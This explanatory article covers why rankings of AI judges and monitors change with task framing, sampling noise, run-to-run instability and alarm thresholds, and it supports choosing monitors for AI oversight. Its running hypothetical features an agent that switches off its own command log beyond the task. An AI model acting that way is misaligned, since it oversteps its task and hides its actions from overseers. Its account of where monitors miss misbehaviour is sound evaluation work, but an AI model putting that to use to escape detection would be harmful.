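# Why rankings of AI judges and monitors change with the task, and how to choose a monitor

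## What judges and monitors do, and how they are ranked

In AI research, a judge is a language model that assesses the output of another model. Developers use judges to grade answers, compare chatbots and check whether a response breaks a rule, because people can read only a small fraction of what AI systems now write. A monitor is a judge that looks for misbehaviour in transcripts, which are records of what an AI system received, wrote and did. Much monitoring concerns agents, which are models that run commands, edit files and operate other software over many steps with little supervision.

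Laboratories already rely on monitors to watch their own agents. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a layered system for OpenAI's internal traffic. One layer is a "model-based reviewer", and human responders back up the automated layers. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally, and developers often build these monitors from their own internal models. Someone at the laboratory therefore has to choose which model to use as a monitor, and would naturally check which one does best in published tests.

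A judge's rank can change with the benchmark. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on three benchmarks: MT-Bench, which records human preferences between chatbot answers; JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct; and RewardBench, which pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, and DeepSeek V3.2 fell from third to thirteenth. Norman and colleagues report that only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 placed in the top three on all three benchmarks, but their own figures put Opus 4.6 fourth on RewardBench, a thousandth of a point behind third place.

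Tests of monitors make the choice of model no clearer than the tests above, in which judges compared answers. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 3,010 samples, half of them containing misbehaviour. The best model depended on whether missed misbehaviour or false alarms mattered more. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash missed little, while GPT-oss-120b and Grok-4-Fast raised few false alarms. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro performed about equally well as monitors across a variety of basic prompts.

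*RankJudge* (2026) provides some evidence that rankings can be stable. It generates synthetic tests in which a judge must pick the worse of two conversations. Its ranking of 21 frontier judges held up under different ways of curating the test, a different rating system and smaller samples. But all of these checks kept the question the same, so they don't show whether the ranking would change with a different question.

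### A monitor is a model and a prompt

Storf and colleagues define a monitor as a language model paired with the prompt that tells it what to do, and its performance depends on both. When they tried 15 prompts on one open model, Kimi K2.6, the prompt that did best on their training data raised the test score by 0.19 over an untuned baseline prompt, on a scale where a perfect monitor scores 1 and a random one 0.1. Testing the model with only the baseline prompt would therefore have badly underrated it. More elaborate tuning, including further training of the model, added no significant improvement.

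*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) makes the same argument about rankings of agents. Each row on a leaderboard describes a whole configuration, including the model, its tools, its prompts and its stopping rule. Huang argues that supporting a claim about the model alone requires testing each model in several set-ups and several models in each set-up. For monitors, that would mean running the same set of prompts on several models, as Storf and colleagues did with 15 prompts and three models. Most published rankings rest on one or two prompts, so a claim that a model is the best monitor usually means only that it was the best with the prompts tested.

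### One transcript, five questions

The prompt also settles what the monitor has to do. An invented example shows how much can vary. A user asks an agent to free some space on a company's server by deleting temporary files more than thirty days old. The agent then takes five steps:

1. It lists the largest folders on the disk.
2. It deletes the old temporary files.
3. It switches off the log that records its own commands.
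4. It measures the free space.
5. It runs the server's usual test, which passes.

Step 3 is the only bad action. Nobody asked for it, the task did not need it, and it hides whatever the agent does next.

The simplest task for a monitor is classification: deciding whether a transcript contains misbehaviour. The right answer for this transcript is yes, but a monitor can give it for the wrong reason. A monitor that objects to the deletion in step 2, which the user requested, scores as well as one that correctly objects to step 3.

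Asking which step went wrong, a task called localization, exposes that accident because the only correct answer is "step 3". The prompt may also reveal that one of the steps is bad. The monitor then no longer has to decide whether to raise an alarm, and a blind guess is right one time in five.

Suppose the laboratory instead prompts the monitor for a severity score from 1 to 10, and the monitor returns a 6. Whether that counts as an alarm depends on the threshold the laboratory sets. The same score catches the agent if the threshold is 5 but not if it is 7. Storf and colleagues used this kind of score to measure suspicion, because it did significantly better than a yes-or-no answer when false alarms had to be rare. Suspicion differs from severity, since a monitor could be nearly certain that the agent switched off the log on purpose and still rate the act as minor.

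In a comparison, the monitor receives the transcript alongside another, in which the agent cleans the disk and leaves the log alone, and must pick the worse one. This requires no threshold, so the monitor can choose correctly even if it would have passed both transcripts, or flagged both, when judging them separately. It also cannot raise a false alarm in the ordinary sense, since one of the two is always worse. Comparisons are a convenient way to test a judge, but they represent deployment poorly, because a deployed monitor sees transcripts one at a time and most are harmless.

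In the final case, four hundred steps of harmless work come before the same five steps, and the monitor gets the original yes-or-no question, with the same wording and answer format. The bad action is now step 403, so the monitor has to find it among a lot of irrelevant material.

The agent did the same thing in all five cases, but the task framing changed, which covers the wording of the prompt, the form of the answer, the amount of context and what the prompt asks for. Real tests differ in the same ways. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), some monitoring systems return a yes or no and others a score, and some make a single call to a model while others use a pipeline. SHADE-Arena, a test of sabotage by agents, gives the monitor a whole transcript and asks for a suspicion score. Yang and colleagues asked for only a yes or no in one format and for quoted evidence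 as well in another. They tested only detection and did not ask their monitors to locate the responsible step. Such choices can affect which judge or monitor does best. On the benchmark C2-Faith, for example, the judges rank in a different order for detecting an error than for locating it.

### The measures

Most of the scores in this field come from four counts: bad cases the judge flagged, bad cases it missed, good cases it flagged and good cases it passed. The counts below come from *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), which compares two judges on 1,000 labelled cases, 83 of them violations. The kappa values follow from the same counts.

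| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 63 | 47 |
| Violations missed | 20 | 36 |
| Good cases flagged | 133 | 69 |
| Good cases passed | 784 | 848 |
| Detection rate | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Miss rate | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Net discrimination | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Share of all cases judged correctly | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |

The detection rate is the share of bad cases that the judge flags, 63 of 83 for judge A. The miss rate is the share of bad cases that it does not flag. The false-alarm rate is the share of good cases that it flags, 133 of 917 for judge A. Net discrimination, also called Youden's J, is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags at random, however often it flags.

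Judge A has higher net discrimination, but Judge B judges a larger share of cases correctly, largely because 917 of the 1,000 cases are good and B flags fewer of those. A judge that never flagged anything would have a higher share correct than either, at 0.92.

Cohen's kappa tries to repair this by discounting agreement that would arise by chance. If p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e the share expected by chance, then

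κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Judge A flags 19.6% of the cases, and 8.3% of all cases are violations. Two raters flagging at random at those rates would agree on about 75% of cases. Judge A's observed agreement is 84.7%, so its kappa is (0.847 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754), or 0.38. The correction for chance agreement can be large. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human verdict 85% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51, although part of that gap probably comes from ties, which the raw percentage leaves out.

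Kappa still ranks judge B first because of the mix of cases. If half the cases had been violations and both judges had kept the same detection and false-alarm rates, kappa would have equalled net discrimination, and judge A would have scored 0.61 to judge B's 0.49. Collot and colleagues prefer net discrimination because it does not change with the mix of cases, and because it determines how much of the true difference between two models a judge reports. If a model misbehaves in a share x of its responses, a judge with detection rate D and false-alarm rate F will report a share of Dx + F(1 − x), so the reported difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by D − F, which is net discrimination. A true gap of ten percentage points would appear as about six with judge A and about five with judge B.

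That is a good argument for comparing models, but it carries less weight for someone who has to review the alarms. Suppose that one transcript in a thousand is bad and the rates in the table hold. In 100,000 transcripts, judge A would catch 76 of the 100 bad ones and raise about 14,500 false alarms, while judge B would catch 57 and raise about 7,500. A team that can review 8,000 transcripts could check all of B's alarms but not all of A's, whatever the judges' net discrimination.

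When a monitor returns a score, the laboratory chooses the threshold above which a transcript is flagged. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more bad transcripts. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen bad transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5. AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it includes performance at false-alarm rates that no laboratory would tolerate. Because two monitors' curves can cross, the one with the higher AUROC may detect less at the rates a laboratory would accept. Storf and colleagues therefore count only the part of the curve where the false-alarm rate is below 20%, rescaled so that a perfect monitor still scores 1. Kimi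 K2.6's gain of 0.19 is in this partial AUROC.

Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho measure how closely two whole rankings agree. Kendall's tau takes the number of pairs of competitors that the two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Both are 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly opposite ones. If four monitors finish in the order A, B, C, D on the yes-or-no question and B, A, C, D on the question of which step went wrong, five of the six pairs agree, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, and rho is 0.8. Both figures would be the same if C and D had changed places instead. A laboratory that will deploy only the winner is affected only by a swap at the top, and a high rank correlation does not rule that out.

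### Ranking judges and ranking models with judges

Papers in this literature rank judges by how well they judge, or rank the models whose work a judge has assessed, and often do both. Huang gives an example of the second kind of ranking from AgentRewardBench, a collection of agent runs with expert labels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first among the agents under the experts' labels, while GPT-4o ranks first under the labels of a GPT-4o-mini judge. This change in the ranking of agents does not show which judge to use under a different task framing.

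Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured both things on the same data. Five judges each assessed 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers on which users had already voted. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed most with the votes, with a kappa of 0.30, and GPT-6 Luna agreed least, with 0.05. Han and Kim also ranked the nine chatbots by each judge's verdicts and compared each ranking with the one from the human votes. Kendall's tau was 0.89 for Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.67 for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 0.17 for Luna. They caution that a verdict can match the voters' preferences without being correct.

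Flash-Lite agreed poorly with individual votes, yet it put 34 of the 36 pairs of chatbots in the same order as the voters did. Averaging explains much of this difference. A single vote is one user's opinion and a single verdict may be a mistake, but most pairs were compared about a hundred times, and over that many comparisons, errors that don't consistently favour one chatbot tend to cancel out.

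Averaging does not help a monitor in this way. Given enough responses from two models, Judge B in the table could still show correctly which one breaks the rules more often, even though it misses 36 of the 83 violations. But if Judge B were the monitor and one of those 36 were an agent switching off its own log, the laboratory would not find out from the monitor. Choosing a monitor therefore requires ranking the judges themselves, based on their verdicts on individual transcripts.

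## Real and apparent changes in a ranking

A rank reversal occurs when judge A beats judge B under one task framing and loses to it under another. Some reversals happen because the judges are good at different tasks. Others arise by chance from the sample, or would disappear if the laboratory changed a threshold. A simple statistical model helps separate these cases.

### The additive model

The model treats a judge's score under a framing as a sum of five parts:

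score = overall mean + judge effect + framing effect + judge-by-framing interaction + noise

The overall mean is the average over all judges and framings. The judge effect is how far a judge is generally above or below that average, and the framing effect is how much easier or harder a framing is for judges as a group. The interaction is what a particular judge gains or loses under a particular framing beyond what those two effects predict. Noise is whatever would change with different transcripts or a second run.

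Two judges tested under the same framing share the overall mean and the framing effect, so both cancel when one score is subtracted from the other:

A's lead over B = difference in judge effects + difference in interactions + difference in noise

A framing that lowers every judge's score by the same amount cannot by itself change their order. In Collot and colleagues' table, judge A had a net discrimination of 0.61 and judge B 0.49. If longer transcripts lowered both scores by 0.20, to 0.41 and 0.29, A would still lead by 0.12. For B to overtake A, longer transcripts would have to reduce A's score by over 0.12 more than B's, which is an interaction between judge and transcript length, or noise would have to make up the difference.

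An interaction can also exist without a reversal. If a framing halves every judge's net discrimination, A loses more than B, so the additive model shows an interaction, but A still leads by 0.31 to 0.25. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of multiplication into a model of judges that compare chatbots. The probability that judge k prefers chatbot i to chatbot j is σ(γ_k(s_i − s_j)), where s is a chatbot's quality, σ converts any number into a probability, and γ_k is a positive number that measures how sharply the judge discriminates. A judge with a low γ gives verdicts close to coin flips, but with enough comparisons it would rank the chatbots in the same order as a sharper judge. Establishing a reversal therefore requires checking which judge leads under each framing, as well as testing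 for an interaction.

Smaller gaps make it easier for noise to reorder the judges, as with the near-tie for third place on RewardBench. A study that runs each judge only once under each framing cannot separate an interaction between judge and framing from noise. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, avoids this problem by having every judge score every essay more than once.

### Sampling noise

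Any test uses a limited number of transcripts, and another equally good set would have given somewhat different scores. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For a detection rate D measured on n bad transcripts, it is √(D(1 − D)/n). With 83 bad transcripts, the standard error is 0.047 for judge A's detection rate of 0.76 and 0.054 for judge B's rate of 0.57.

If the two judges had seen separate sets of cases, the standard error of the gap between them would be √(0.047² + 0.054²), or 0.072. The gap of 0.19 would then be 2.7 standard errors, above the conventional threshold of 1.96, but the gap in net discrimination would be only 1.7. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the violations, because the test had so few.

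Testing both judges on the same transcripts usually gives a sharper comparison, because neither can benefit from an easier set. McNemar's test uses this design. It ignores the cases that both judges get right or both get wrong. If b is the number that only A gets right and c the number that only B gets right, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 would arise less than 5% of the time if the judges were equally good. For the 83 violations, b − c must be 16, but b + c depends on how far the judges' catches overlap, which the published totals do not record. If A caught everything that B caught, b is 16, c is 0 and the statistic is 16. If they overlapped as little as possible, b is 36, c is 20 and the statistic is only 4.6. A laboratory comparing monitors should therefore keep each monitor's verdict on each transcript.

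Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared paired and unpaired tests on 40 pairs of language models from a public leaderboard. The paired test typically needed less than half as many questions. Even so, four of the nine pairs of neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions, were too close to rank reliably. The number rose to six once Kotawala accounted for similarities between questions on the same subject. AutoMonitor-Bench has only a quarter as many samples as MMLU-Pro, and its transcripts may also resemble each other when they are built from the same scenario.

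The sample a laboratory needs follows from Kotawala's formula. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap δ between two monitors, it needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

transcripts, where d is the share on which exactly one of the monitors is right. For a gap of five percentage points in detection rate between monitors that disagree on a fifth of bad transcripts, n is about 620, all of them bad.

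When judges' scores are close together, small errors in the scores can change their ranks a lot. If ten judges' true detection rates lie within two points of each other and the standard error is five points, their order is mostly luck. A judge could move from second to ninth on a new sample without getting any worse, so a change in rank is hard to interpret without the change in score.

### Run-to-run instability

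A judge can also give different answers to the same question, partly because language models usually choose their words with some randomness. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise and calls the variation between samples of questions data noise. Their variances add up to the total variance, but averaging repeated runs reduces only prediction noise. On a coding test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that two models must differ by 11 points to be told apart reliably in an unpaired comparison with one run each. Pairing the models' results on each question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

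In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict. This rate averaged 24% in about half of the pairs and 3% in the rest. Yagubyan chose closely matched answers, so the rates would probably be lower on a more varied set. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers, so some of the changes in verdict may come from a preference for the first answer rather than from chance.

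Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero reduced the rates to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Voting also helped, since a majority of 11 verdicts matched the majority of all 50 about 95% of the time, compared with 87% for a single verdict. But voting cannot remove a consistent difference between judges. After 50 votes each, the two judges' majority verdicts still differed on 7 of the 29 pairs.

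In a preregistered audit, *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) asked a model for the probability that each of four partly written arithmetic solutions was correct, then repeated the requests in the same test window. The median Spearman's rho between the two rankings of the four solutions was only 0.40, below the minimum of 0.90 they had set in advance. The audit logged 52,988 attempted requests, but the median comes from 31 groups of four solutions.

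The model had almost nothing to rank in most of those groups, because the four solutions were all right or all wrong in about 84% of the tasks. The closest two estimates in a group typically differed by less than a billionth, so although estimates typically moved by less than 0.01 between runs, that was enough to change the order. The 0.40 is therefore weak evidence about what would happen in repeated tests of judges whose abilities clearly differ.

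Zhu and Zhang also sent the same 100 requests twice, a day apart, each asking for a ranking of ten solutions, and 78 of the rankings came back unchanged. In a follow-up, repeats within a day agreed no better than repeats across days, which is evidence against their first suspicion that the service had changed overnight. Services from four providers reproduced between 74% and 88% of rankings. One possible cause is that servers process many users' requests together, which slightly alters the arithmetic. When Zhu and Zhang ran a model on their own server, agreement fell from 99% to 89% once they added other traffic, though they do not claim that this explains the commercial services' results. A laboratory that fixes its monitor's model version and prompt should still expect some verdicts to change.

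How much this instability changes a ranking depends on the judge and on the gaps between the systems being ranked. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero to rank ten chatbots. On the benchmark Arena-Hard, verdicts differed between two runs in 0.13% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B's repeated scores for translations varied nearly five times as much as Qwen-2.5-7B's.

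Over Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, most of the changes in verdict cancelled out, and Kendall's tau between two runs of the same judge averaged at least 0.90. However, chatbots that were nearly tied could still swap places. Haiku hardly ever changed a verdict, yet its top five changed in at least 36% of the pairs of runs because two chatbots were nearly tied for fifth place.

Ayyagari also separated the two kinds of noise. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the choice of prompts alone left six of the nine neighbouring pairs of chatbots unresolved. Run-to-run changes alone left three unresolved, and the two together left six. More prompts would therefore have helped that ranking more than extra runs. But Wang found that run-to-run noise, or prediction noise, was usually the larger of the two in paired comparisons of models, so a laboratory has to measure both before deciding whether to spend its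 budget on more prompts or more runs.

### Thresholds and metrics

Two monitors can also change places when nothing moves except the threshold. The binormal model, a standard description of ROC curves, shows how. It assumes that a monitor's scores follow one bell curve for good transcripts and another for bad ones. Let the good transcripts have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the bad ones a mean of m and a standard deviation of s. If z is the normal quantile of the false-alarm rate, the threshold lies at −z. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, z is −2.33 and the threshold is 2.33. The share of bad transcripts above the threshold is then

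detection rate = Φ((m + z)/s) = Φ(a + b·z),

where a = m/s, b = 1/s and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The area under the curve is Φ(a/√(1 + b²)).

Suppose monitor X has a = 2.0 and b = 1.0, and monitor Y has a = 1.6 and b = 0.6. X has an AUROC of 0.921, slightly higher than Y's 0.915. Their detection rates are as follows.

| False-alarm rate | Monitor X | Monitor Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14% | 40% |
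| 1% | 37% | 58% |
| 5% | 64% | 73% |
| 16% | 84% | 84% |
| 30% | 93% | 90% |

Monitor Y's scores for bad transcripts are more spread out. Many are high enough to clear even a strict threshold, but others are similar to the scores of good transcripts, so Y misses them unless the threshold is low. The curves cross at a false-alarm rate of about 16%. X has the higher AUROC because it detects slightly more bad transcripts at every false-alarm rate above that. A laboratory that can tolerate one false alarm per hundred good transcripts should use Y. Choosing X for its higher AUROC would lower the laboratory's detection rate by 21 percentage points, a loss known as the selection regret.

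A monitor with a high AUROC can also detect poorly in practice. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested monitors that use an agent's activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it works. At a threshold meant to hold false alarms to 5%, one monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 caught only 64% of bad cases, short of the study's 80% target.

When a monitor is asked a yes-or-no question, its threshold depends on how readily the model answers yes, and the laboratory does not set it. Changing the wording of the question can shift it. On AutoMonitor-Bench, some monitors missed little and others raised few false alarms. Such a difference could reflect different abilities or only different thresholds, and a single miss rate and false-alarm rate for each monitor may not be enough to tell which. Comparing the monitors at the same false-alarm rate would be enough, but that requires scores,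 or enough repeated votes to serve as scores.

### A true interaction

If one judge ranks above another on one task and below it on a second, and the reversal persists on new transcripts, over repeated runs and at matched false-alarm rates, the cause is a true interaction between judge and task. Unlike noise, this interaction does not shrink as the test grows.

Rank correlation alone cannot identify an interaction. Han and Kim found that every judge's tau was compatible with random errors, because a ranking of nine chatbots contains so little information. They found a pattern in the errors when they checked which companies' chatbots benefited. GPT-6 Luna scored Anthropic's chatbots 0.245 higher than the human voters did, on a scale where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, Luna failed to settle on the voters' preference in 16 of 23 pairs. Luna ran with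 its reasoning switched off, so the problem may lie in that setting rather than in the model. Xu and colleagues show that extra data can even do harm when an analysis wrongly treats all judges as equally discriminating, because the confidence intervals narrow around the wrong scores.

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) reports a reversal too large for noise to explain, though in the ranking of the models being assessed, not of the judges. Young gave 12 reasoning models questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer and collected 10,276 cases in which a model switched to that answer. Three classifiers then decided whether the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, acknowledged the hint, which Young counted as faithful. The first searched for set phrases. The second, called the pipeline, added a panel of three language models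 for cases that the search missed. The third was Claude Sonnet 4.

The phrase search rated 74.4% of the cases faithful, the pipeline 82.6% and Sonnet 69.7%. The differences between these methods varied by model, so they changed the ranking. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the pipeline, at 98.9%, and seventh under Sonnet, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B was ninth under the pipeline and third under Sonnet. Spearman's rho between these two rankings was 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.90, so the degree of agreement is uncertain.

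The reversal between Qwen and OLMo is much more certain than that interval suggests. Qwen led by 27 points under the pipeline and trailed by 13 under Sonnet, and the standard error of the gap is below two points in both cases. The same question could appear with up to five hints, so the cases are less independent, but accounting for that would at most roughly double the error. Other positions are less certain. The models ranked fourth, fifth and sixth under Sonnet are within about two points of each other, so their order could easily be chance.

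Young traces the disagreement to two meanings of "acknowledge". Suppose a model writes that a professor suggested answer B, works through the chemistry and arrives at B. The phrase search finds the mention of the professor and counts the case as faithful. Sonnet has to decide whether the hint was a reason for the answer, and can conclude that the model relied on its own analysis. For flattering hints like this one, the pipeline alone rated 883 cases faithful and Sonnet alone rated 2 cases faithful (McNemar statistic 877).

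A stricter standard does not explain all the differences between the classifiers, because Sonnet was more lenient than the pipeline on hints placed in a question's metadata, and it gave OLMo a higher rate. Young had no human labels, so the study cannot show which classifier judged better. But someone choosing the most faithful model would have picked Qwen based on the pipeline's results and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale based on Sonnet's.

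### When only the winner matters

Top-1 stability is the share of repetitions in which the same competitor comes first. A repetition can be another run, a new sample of transcripts or a different framing. A study has to specify which, because the winner may stay the same under one kind of change but not another.

Kendall's tau is a poor measure of whether the top-ranked monitor has changed. With ten monitors, swapping the top two still gives a tau of 0.96. If the top monitor stays first and the other nine reverse their order, tau is −0.60.

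In Ayyagari's repeated runs, each of the four judges put the same chatbot first all ten times, even though Sonnet 4.5's top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of the pairs of runs. In Zhu and Zhang's next-day test, the first choice stayed the same in 95 of 100 rankings, but the whole order stayed the same in only 78. Both studies repeated an unchanged task, so neither tested whether the first choice stays the same when the task is framed differently.

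Top-1 stability also ignores the size of the gap between monitors' detection rates. Swapping two monitors whose rates differ by a thousandth counts as much as swapping X and Y at a false-alarm rate of 1%, where the worse monitor misses 21 more of every 100 bad transcripts.

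## Detecting that an error exists and finding where it is

In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) report a reversal between classification (detecting an error) and localization (naming the step where it occurs). The judge with the highest detection rate on single steps was the worst of three at locating the bad step in a whole solution. The gap between the two tasks is large, and other studies have found it too. The change in ranking is much less certain, and most of it comes from false alarms and from how much text the judges saw.

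### Why locating an error is harder

To classify a transcript, a judge needs only enough evidence that something in it is wrong. In the case of the agent that cleaned a disk and switched off its own command log at step 3, a monitor could correctly raise an alarm just by noticing that the log has no record of steps 4 and 5. To locate the misbehaviour, the monitor would have to trace that gap back to step 3 and rule out the other four steps.

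A simple model shows what this costs. Suppose a judge reads the steps in order and names the first one that looks wrong. It flags a bad step with probability D and a good step with probability F. If the only error is at step j, the judge names the right step with probability

D(1 − F)^(j − 1),

because it must first pass every earlier step. With D = 0.95 and F = 0.05, the judge would be right 95% of the time about an error at step 1, but only 66% of the time about an error at step 8. It would still flag at least 96% of the transcripts with an error at step 8, since a false alarm on an earlier step counts as a detection. It would also flag about half of all flawless 13-step transcripts.

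Locating an error also requires a rule for which step counts as the error, because one mistake often leads to others. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses a counterfactual rule for failed tasks. An error is decisive if correcting that action, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones proceeding correctly, would have made the task succeed. If several errors qualify, the earliest counts. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) uses the same rule, while *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) looks for the earliest error that the agent did not later correct.

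Neither rule suits the agent that switched off the log. The disk was clean and the server passed its test, so there is no failure to trace back to a decisive error. If the agent had switched the log back on at the end, it would arguably be excused under the second rule. A laboratory looking for misbehaviour needs a different rule, such as looking for the first step that nobody authorized.

Even with a clear rule, people find the work hard. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, three experts each spent 23 to 31 hours labelling 184 logs of failed tasks, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

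### What C2-Faith measured

Mittal and Arike started from PRM800K, a collection of model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems in which people had labelled the individual steps. They kept 450 solutions, with a median length of 13 steps, in which the annotators had approved every step. In each solution, a language model rewrote one step from the middle so that it still sounded plausible but no longer followed from the steps before it. For example, "add 19x" might become "subtract 19x". The other steps stayed the same.

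Three judges then did two tasks. In the first, a judge saw a solution only up to a marked step and had to decide whether that step followed from the earlier ones. In the second, it saw the whole solution and had to give the number of the first step that did not follow, or −1 if every step did. Mittal and Arike also ran both tasks on the original solutions to measure false alarms. The table gives the results in percent, with net discrimination in percentage points.

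| | o4-mini | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Marked step** | | | |
| Detection rate | 92.0 | 82.7 | 94.7 |
| False-alarm rate | 10.4 | 11.4 | 29.6 |
| Net discrimination | 81.6 | 71.3 | 65.1 |
| **Whole solution** | | | |
| Detection rate (any step named) | 94.2 | 89.3 | 88.4 |
| False-alarm rate | 40.4 | 54.9 | 49.3 |
| Net discrimination | 53.8 | 34.4 | 39.1 |
| Exact step named | 68.0 | 57.6 | 55.8 |

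On whole solutions, each judge detected an error 26 to 33 percentage points more often than it identified the right step. When o4-mini reported an error, it identified the right step 72% of the time, compared with about 64% for the other two. The judges also reported errors in 40% to 55% of the flawless solutions, so they probably detected some of the real errors by chance.

When the judges named the wrong step, it tended to be too early. On average, o4-mini's answer came 1.20 steps before the true error, GPT-4.1's 0.82 and DeepSeek's 0.44. Although o4-mini was the best of the three at localization, early answers accounted for about nine-tenths of its total distance from the right step. Mittal and Arike suggest that the judges stop at the first suspicious step, as the judge in the simple model does.

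In the first task, the altered steps that o4-mini caught contained more mathematical symbols than those it missed. Symbols give a judge something definite to check, while a wrong sentence in ordinary language can still read smoothly. The results may therefore not apply as well to agents, whose transcripts contain a lot of ordinary language.

A separate task tested whether judges notice missing reasoning. Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of a solution's middle steps and asked the judges to score, from 0 to 4, how much of the necessary reasoning remained. With 70% deleted, the judges' average scores were between 2.9 and 3.3, while the reference scores averaged 2.2. Spearman's rho with the reference scores was 0.33 for both o4-mini and GPT-4.1 but 0.15 for DeepSeek. GPT-4.1 also produced the reference scores, using the complete solution and the list of deleted steps, so the exact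 scores are less reliable than the finding that all three judges were too generous.

### Does the ranking reverse?

Mittal and Arike report that the rankings "invert" between the two tasks: DeepSeek leads at detection and o4-mini leads at localization. DeepSeek's lead at detection was 2.7 percentage points, or 12 of the 450 solutions, and was not statistically significant (p = 0.090). DeepSeek also flagged nearly three times as many correct steps as o4-mini did. Mittal and Arike note this and recommend o4-mini overall.

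The binormal model from the previous section can be used to estimate roughly how DeepSeek would have done with a stricter threshold. If the scores for good and bad steps are equally spread out (b = 1), DeepSeek's two rates imply that a is about 2.15. At o4-mini's false-alarm rate of 10.4%, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 would then each have detected about 81% of the altered steps, compared with o4-mini's 92%. The assumption of equal spread is untested, but these estimates suggest that DeepSeek's detection rate was high because it flagged steps more readily, not because it was better at telling altered steps from good ones.

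o4-mini has the highest net discrimination on both tasks, leading the runner-up by more than three standard errors on each. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek swap second and third place between the tasks, but that could easily be chance. GPT-4.1 leads DeepSeek by 6.2 points on marked steps (1.9 standard errors, if the two sets of results are treated as independent) and trails it by 4.7 points on whole solutions (1.2 standard errors). On exact localization, the two are less than two points apart, so their order there means little.

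The two tasks also differ in context and number of steps. To assess a single marked step, the judge received only the text up to that step. To locate an error, it received the whole solution and had about 13 steps to assess. A change in ranking could therefore come from either of these differences or from the question itself.

The second task allows detection and localization to be compared on the same text, because a judge that names any step has also classified the solution as faulty. On whole solutions, o4-mini had the highest detection rate, followed by GPT-4.1 and then DeepSeek, and the order was the same for naming the exact step. The main reversal in rankings therefore appears between marked steps and whole solutions, and disappears when detection and localization use the same text. This comparison is limited because a judge that names the right step is also counted as detecting an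 error, so the two scores are bound to be related.

DeepSeek's false alarms also suggest that the change of format mattered. If it had flagged each of 13 correct steps independently at its marked-step rate of 29.6%, it would have flagged 99% of flawless solutions, but it flagged 49%. Its false alarms may cluster in certain solutions, or it may be more likely to flag a step that the prompt singles out. A cleaner experiment would show judges the same whole solution twice, asking once about a marked step and once which step is wrong.

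Mittal and Arike used one prompt for each task and say that this limits any claim about what a judge cannot do. Another prompt might have made DeepSeek stricter about what counts as an error, or stopped o4-mini from choosing an early step. The errors are also artificial, which could affect localization. The later steps are unchanged, so they don't build on the mistake as those in a real solution usually would. In *TrajAD*, which tests agents, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by inserting an error and then having a model write the rest of the transcript so that it follows from the error.

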